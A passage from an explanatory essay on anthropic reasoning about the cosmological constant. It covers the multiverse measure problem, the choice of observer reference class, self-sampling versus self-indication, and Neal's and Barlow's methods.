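The cube rule is also only approximate for stars. Oh and colleagues ran separate simulations with fluctuations reduced by amounts that, under this rule, should have the same effect as increasing Λ. Their fitted formulas imply that a hundredfold increase in Λ reduces the number of stars by a factor of about 170, while the supposedly equivalent reduction in the fluctuations reduces it by a factor of about 570.

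Bousso and colleagues expect the problem to almost vanish in a causal diamond, where galaxy formation doesn't limit Λ. Sorini and colleagues hope that varying more constants might rescue the anthropic explanation. In one of their examples, extra matter compensates for a larger Λ. But that change would make large values of Λ more habitable, and so make ours less typical.

### The measure problem

Inflation is the very rapid expansion of the early universe. In many theories, it always continues somewhere and keeps producing new "pocket" universes, each of them infinite. The share of observers who measure a particular Λ is then one infinite number divided by another.

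The same difficulty arises with whole numbers. In the usual order, half of them are even. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., with two odd numbers before each even one, also includes every whole number exactly once, but only a third of its entries are even. A *measure* is a rule for how to count in a multiverse, and different measures give different probabilities.

The obvious rule of counting everything that happens before a certain time, then letting that time go to infinity, fails because new space appears so quickly that nearly all pockets are newborn at any given time. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) explain the problem in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*. Observers who evolved a billion years faster than us would have about exp(10⁶⁰) times as much space to live in. Nearly everyone should therefore live earlier in their pocket's history than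 we do and find the radiation left over from the Big Bang warmer than the 2.73 degrees above absolute zero that we measure. This is called the *youngness paradox*.

De Simone and colleagues measure time by how much space has expanded instead of in years. Their *scale-factor cut-off* counts everything that happens before space has stretched by a given factor. With this cut-off, the advantage of evolving a billion years faster shrinks to about 20%. It also makes a large Λ less likely, because exponential expansion starts sooner and space reaches the cut-off before many observers have had time to appear. Values more than about ten times ours become very unlikely.

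To make this prediction, they assume that observers need a halo of at least 10¹² solar masses and five billion years. Our Λ is within two standard deviations of the mean if life in universes with a negative Λ can survive until the final collapse, and within one if it ends when contraction begins. The fit stays good if the minimum mass is only 10¹⁰ solar masses, so this prediction is less sensitive than the standard one to the choice of galaxy.

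Some reasons for preferring the scale-factor cut-off have nothing to do with Λ. It avoids the youngness paradox, and its predictions depend very little on how the multiverse began. It also avoids a problem with the standard calculation, which implicitly uses a measure that compares equal-sized regions of different pockets. That measure gives exponentially more weight to universes that inflated for longer, so it predicts density fluctuations that are either far too large or far too small.

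If these were the only reasons for choosing the cut-off, its success in predicting Λ would be a real test. But De Simone and colleagues don't derive the cut-off from theory, which they write has given little guidance. They propose judging measures by how well their predictions match the data, including Λ. Barnes and colleagues object that a suitable measure can make any value of Λ practically certain, so a good fit is no reason to choose a measure. This objection is right about a measure chosen for its fit to Λ, but it has less force against one chosen on other evidence before being compared with Λ.

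The good fit also depends on how the calculation treats matter that has collapsed into galaxies. *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) calculates that the cut-off roughly predicts our Λ if one ignores this collapse. With De Simone and colleagues' own rule for collapsed regions, the predicted Λ is much larger. This is probably because space inside a galaxy has stopped expanding, so time measured by expansion stops there too, and observers in galaxies never reach the cut-off.

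### Newer proposals and changing dark energy

The measure problem is still open. According to *Counting AdS Vacua* (2025), which estimates the number of negative-Λ universes that string theory allows, the distribution of Λ that the anthropic argument needs is unsettled. The paper doesn't offer a solution to the measure problem. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026) counts observers within a causal patch, a region closely related to the causal diamond, but uses the count to predict the properties of dark matter rather than the value of Λ.

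Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, weights each universe by how long observers can exist in it. Observations made at the same cosmic time count only once, however many observers make them. With a positive Λ, this weighting would depend heavily on how long life can last in the far future, which is also a problem for MANO. Huang avoids this by making Λ negative and adding the positive energy of an axion field, a hypothetical field that changes slowly. The sum is positive for a while and drives the acceleration we see, but every universe eventually collapses. Observers can typically exist for a few tens of billions of years.

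Huang finds a probability of about 40% that a random moment in this period falls when matter makes up between 10% and 90% of the total density. Matter makes up about 30% today. So a weighting that favors long-lived universes doesn't have to make our observations improbable the way MANO does. But the range from 10% to 90% is wide, and Huang doesn't claim that this weighting is better than the others.

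In Huang's fit to current data, a constant Λ is disfavored at 2.7 standard deviations, which is suggestive but well short of a discovery. If dark energy does change with time, a theory would have to explain both its present density and its rate of change. The density would still have to be low while galaxies form, but MANO's calculation assumes that Λ lasts forever, and its trillion-year wait could not be completed in a universe that collapses.

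## Is there a right class of observers to count?

For predicting a future measurement, a good class to count is everyone who knows exactly what we know. Explaining a value that astronomers have already measured is harder, because we have to define the class without using our knowledge of that value, and nobody has found a rule for how much other knowledge to leave out. For Λ, whether most of the observations in MANO count depends on that choice.

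### Observers who know what we know

Garriga and Vilenkin name Starkman and Trotta among the recent critics of the anthropic prediction, and read the critics as objecting mainly to the arbitrary choice of reference class. They reply that the ideal class is precise and consists of all observers with identical information. In an endlessly inflating multiverse, an observer awaiting the result of a measurement has infinitely many such counterparts. She can't tell which of them she is, so she should treat herself as a random one. The class splits when the results come in, and the probability of each result is the fraction of the class that sees it.

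The class of observers who know what we know can't explain Λ, because they have all measured the same value. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore disregard the value of Λ and use a wider class of human-like observers who measure it independently.

Most of the observations in MANO fall outside such a class. Trotta and Starkman count looking up Λ in old records as an observation, but it isn't an independent measurement. A civilization that measures Λ again remembers the first result, so it has different information from someone measuring Λ for the first time. The late observers who dominate MANO live in a cold, almost empty universe, while our sky is at 2.73 degrees above absolute zero and full of galaxies, so we know we are not among them. We can leave the value of Λ out of our reasoning even though we know it.

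The same reasoning is also a problem for the standard calculation, which uses the fraction of matter that *ever* ends up in galaxies and so includes observers who live at very different times from us. Garriga and Vilenkin accept wide classes of observers as a practical necessity. They say we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to until we have evidence that we aren't, and then narrow the class. We have such evidence, since we know roughly when we live.

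*Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* instead favors a universal class of all "observer-moments", meaning all conscious perceptions. Unlike MANO, this class would include only perceptions that actually occur.

### Astronomers and citizens

Counting people can also give a different answer from counting civilizations. Garriga and Vilenkin imagine equal numbers of large and small civilizations, say of 900 and 100 people, in which nobody knows the size of their own. Each civilization has one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal its size. Half of all astronomers live in large civilizations, so an astronomer should put the probability that hers is large at 50%. But 900 of every 1,000 people live in large civilizations, so an ordinary citizen should put it at 90%.

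The citizens' 90% and the astronomer's 50% are both right. If every citizen bets on "large", 90% of them win, while only half the astronomers would win the same bet. The astronomer should advise the citizens to use 90%. But if she picks one citizen at random to be her friend, the friend should switch to 50%, because he was nine times as likely to live in a large civilization but anyone there was only a ninth as likely to be picked, and the two factors cancel.

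Garriga and Vilenkin conclude that the two ways of counting disagree only when people don't know how large their civilization is and its size is correlated with the result. They consider this unlikely. MANO has the correlation, since a civilization can make far more observations if Λ is small. We also don't know how many observations our descendants will make, but they will know that they live late, so none of them could be us. For Λ, whether to count people or civilizations therefore matters much less than whether to include the far future.

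### How much to set aside

The phrase "human-like" hides another choice. Maor and colleagues argue that the result depends on whether "life" means life like ours, whose needs we can predict, or any life able to measure Λ. They write the probability that life finds a small Λ in terms of three quantities:

P(small Λ | life) = αβ + (1 − α)γ

Here α is the probability that life is like ours, β is the probability that life like ours finds a small Λ, and γ is the same probability for other life. Weinberg's argument concerns β, which Maor and colleagues set to 1. If α is 1% and γ is close to zero, the total probability of finding a small Λ is only about 1%. Nobody knows α or γ. Maor and colleagues compare us to a scientist in an isolated New Guinea village a thousand years ago, who sees only jungle beyond her valley and concludes that all people come from her village.

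Restricting the class to life like ours avoids the problem, and it is reasonable because we know what we are like. But Maor and colleagues also show that a class can be too narrow to explain anything, since the observed Λ is almost certain given that their own paper exists. The class of human-like observers is narrower than the class of all life, for which nobody can calculate the probability, but it is still wide enough that its members could have found a Λ many times larger than ours.

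Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, looks for a principle that determines which observers to count. He considers it too strict to count only observers with identical information. In Bostrom's example of 100 prisoners, 90 of them in blue cells, each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, even though their memories differ. Friederich proposes including exactly those observers whom one could possibly be, given one's background information. A prisoner's memories don't tell him which cell he is in, so all 100 prisoners count.

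With our full information, however, this rule also excludes everyone who measures a different Λ. To explain Λ, we have to apply the rule to only part of what we know, and Friederich thinks there is probably no single best way to choose that part. His two guidelines are that it should let us work out how many observers we could be under each theory, and that it should let us give each theory a reasonable probability. Several different classes of observers could meet both.

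If we disregard Λ, Friederich's rule lets us either use or disregard the temperature of our sky, and the two resulting classes of observers can give quite different predictions. If we use the temperature, we must also disregard the expansion rate, because in a flat universe with our mix of matter and radiation the two together determine Λ. A universe with ten times our Λ cools to our temperature after about 8 billion years, and one with 100 times our Λ after about 4 billion, which is less than the age of the Earth. If observers typically take as long to evolve as we did, few in this class measure a very large Λ, so our value looks more typical than in the standard calculation. If we disregard the temperature too, the class includes observers from every date, including those counted in MANO.

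Data can't settle which class is right either. Srednicki and Hartle suggested testing rival classes against observations, as physicists test theories. Friederich replies that repeated tosses can reveal a coin's true bias, but that there is no true probability of being one observer instead of another. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that different assumptions about the class and about our typicality can lead to the same prediction, so a successful prediction wouldn't identify the right assumptions.

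### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object to treating ourselves as a random draw. Suppose one theory says that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and vastly outnumber humans, while another says that Jupiter is uninhabited. It would be absurd to reject the first theory merely because it would make humans atypical. They call this reasoning the *selection fallacy*, because no physical process picked us at random from the solar system. If noticing that one is human were such a draw, the fact that both authors are human would count as two independent draws, which it clearly doesn't.

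The example is an argument against choosing the class carelessly, but it doesn't refute typicality. Friederich points out that we already know we are human, so Jovians are not among the observers we could be. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, likewise include only observers who share all of one's present beliefs about oneself and one's surroundings. They note that if we had to be typical of all life on Earth, we should expect to be single-celled.

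In Azhar and colleagues' version of the story, the "Jovians" are people on Earth who carry a gene with no visible effects. Under one theory, 100 billion people carry the gene and 100 million don't. Under the other, only the 100 million without it exist. Because people don't initially know which group they belong to, Azhar and colleagues argue that assuming one is typical can rationally count against the theory with the larger population. Under that theory, a person has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of lacking the gene, so discovering that one lacks it is strong evidence for the other theory.

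Hartle and Srednicki would instead consider only the probability, under a given theory, that our data occur at least once. In a multiverse large enough to contain every value of Λ, somebody is bound to measure ours, so the measurement couldn't distinguish between any two theories that predict such a multiverse.

They illustrate the rule with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, nearly all with observers, and two equally likely theories, one in which every cycle is red and one in which only one is. If we see red, their formula tells us almost nothing about which theory is true, since both predict that someone sees red. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, attributes this result to confusing "we exist and see red" with "someone exists and sees red". Under their formula, the probabilities that we see red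 and that we see blue can add up to more than 1. His own calculation gives the theory with one red cycle a probability of 1/1001 after we see red.

In *Typicality Defended* (2007), Page had already objected that a theory's probabilities for all possible data should add up to 1. But he agreed with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical, since it may have been very plausible to begin with. *Testing the Multiverse* (2017) similarly treats typicality as a rule of thumb for comparing theories.

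### Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers distinguish two assumptions about what one can infer from being an observer. Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* is another name for typicality. The *self-indication assumption* is that one's own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, tests both on several well-known puzzles.

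In the *doomsday argument*, you are roughly the 60 billionth human ever born. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. By self-sampling, your place in the order of births is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion, so you should become much more confident that humanity will die out early. Self-indication favors the larger total by the same factor, which cancels the effect. The argument also requires future people to be in your reference class.

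MANO puts us in a similar position, among the first few of perhaps 10¹²⁰ observations. A doomsday theorist would conclude that civilizations make far fewer than that, which contradicts an assumption of MANO. To avoid that conclusion, one has to treat our Λ as a random draw from all observations while ignoring how early our observations come.

In the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, a woman is put to sleep and a fair coin is tossed. After heads, she wakes only on Monday. After tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how probable is heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because 100 repetitions would produce about 50 awakenings after heads and 100 after tails. Halfers in effect count experiments, while thirders count awakenings. Self-sampling alone leads to the halfer answer,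 and adding self-indication leads to the thirder answer.

Garriga and Vilenkin use self-indication, for the sake of argument, to answer the Jovian example. The theory with Jovians becomes more probable because it has more observers, and this exactly cancels the penalty for making humans atypical. But self-indication has an awkward consequence that Bostrom calls the *presumptuous philosopher*. If one theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and another predicts ten, the philosopher favors the first by a factor of a trillion, and hardly any experiment could change his mind. Azhar and colleagues reject self-indication for this reason. They give more weight to universes with more observers only when working out what a single theory predicts.

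### Neal's method

Neal shows that the choice of reference class does not affect the result if one accepts both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. Under self-sampling, the probability of your data is the number of observers with the same data divided by the number in the class. Self-indication multiplies each theory's probability by the number in the class, so that number cancels and only the number of observers with your data remains.

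Neal gets the same result more directly from *full non-indexical conditioning*. The evidence is that somebody with all of your memories exists, and a theory gains support if it makes such a person more likely. You don't have to choose a class of observers, and MANO's late observers don't matter because their memories differ from ours. The method fails in an infinite universe, where somebody with your memories is certain to exist under every theory. This is a serious limitation in a dispute about an infinite multiverse. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now and instead considers 10⁶⁰⁰ universes, which are too few to make a duplicate of you likely.

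Neal's method also changes what Λ tells us about whether a multiverse exists. Garriga and Vilenkin compare two theories. In one, Λ varies and observers find themselves where galaxies form. In the other, Λ has a single value that could have been anything up to a scale set by particle physics, and there is no selection. They calculate that the first theory makes our value more probable by a factor of over 10⁶⁰. (Their inputs give a figure closer to 10⁵⁸, which makes no difference to the argument.)

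This comparison is a good answer to anyone who doubts that selection could make a small Λ less surprising, but it doesn't answer Starkman and Trotta, because it assumes that one should count galaxies. Under MANO, the probability density at our value is about 12,000 times lower than when counting galaxies, but it would still be more than 10⁵⁰ times higher than with no selection. The comparison therefore gives no reason to count galaxies instead of possible observations.

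Under Neal's method, even this advantage disappears if both theories contain the same number of universes, because somebody with your memories is then about equally likely to exist in either case. A tiny fraction of the universes have a value like ours if Λ varies, and there is a similarly tiny chance that all of them do if Λ has one unknown value. The factor of 10⁶⁰ therefore depends on ignoring universes without observers, as self-sampling does when used without self-indication.

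Neal thinks this way of reasoning supports conclusions that are too strong. In one of his examples, string theory either allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sets of physical laws, all of which exist somewhere, or allows only one, which nobody has yet identified. Self-sampling alone favors the first possibility by a factor of 10⁴⁹⁰, although the search for a unique set of laws is surely not that hopeless. Under his own method the two are equally likely, and any theory that predicted a small Λ would do far better than both. He therefore regards the anthropic explanation as a last resort. Neal is questioning whether Λ is evidence for a multiverse, while Starkman and Trotta are questioning which Λ we should expect if there is one.

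### When halfers and thirders agree about Λ

Barlow works out what halfers and thirders should predict for Λ in a simplified multiverse. Each possible value of Λ has some chance of occurring in a universe, and the average number of observers in a universe depends on its value of Λ. For a thirder, the probability of measuring a given Λ is always proportional to that average. For a halfer, it also depends on how many universes there are.

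Suppose two values of Λ are equally likely, and one produces 900 observers and the other 100. If only one universe exists, a halfer gives each value 50%, since there are observers either way, while a thirder gives the first value 90%. But if there are many universes of both kinds, all these observers exist and 90% of them measure the first value, so both rules give it 90%. Barlow proves that the two predictions converge as the number of universes grows, and notes that multiverse models typically have enough universes for this.

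With very few universes, the halfer's distribution stays flat over all values of Λ that allow observers. The 0.4% from Weinberg's original bound is based on the same reasoning.

So one can predict Λ within a large multiverse without first solving the Sleeping Beauty problem. But Barlow's calculation takes the number of observers in each universe as given. Halfers and thirders both get the standard prediction if those numbers are proportional to the matter in galaxies, but both find our Λ extremely improbable if MANO's numbers of possible observations are used instead.
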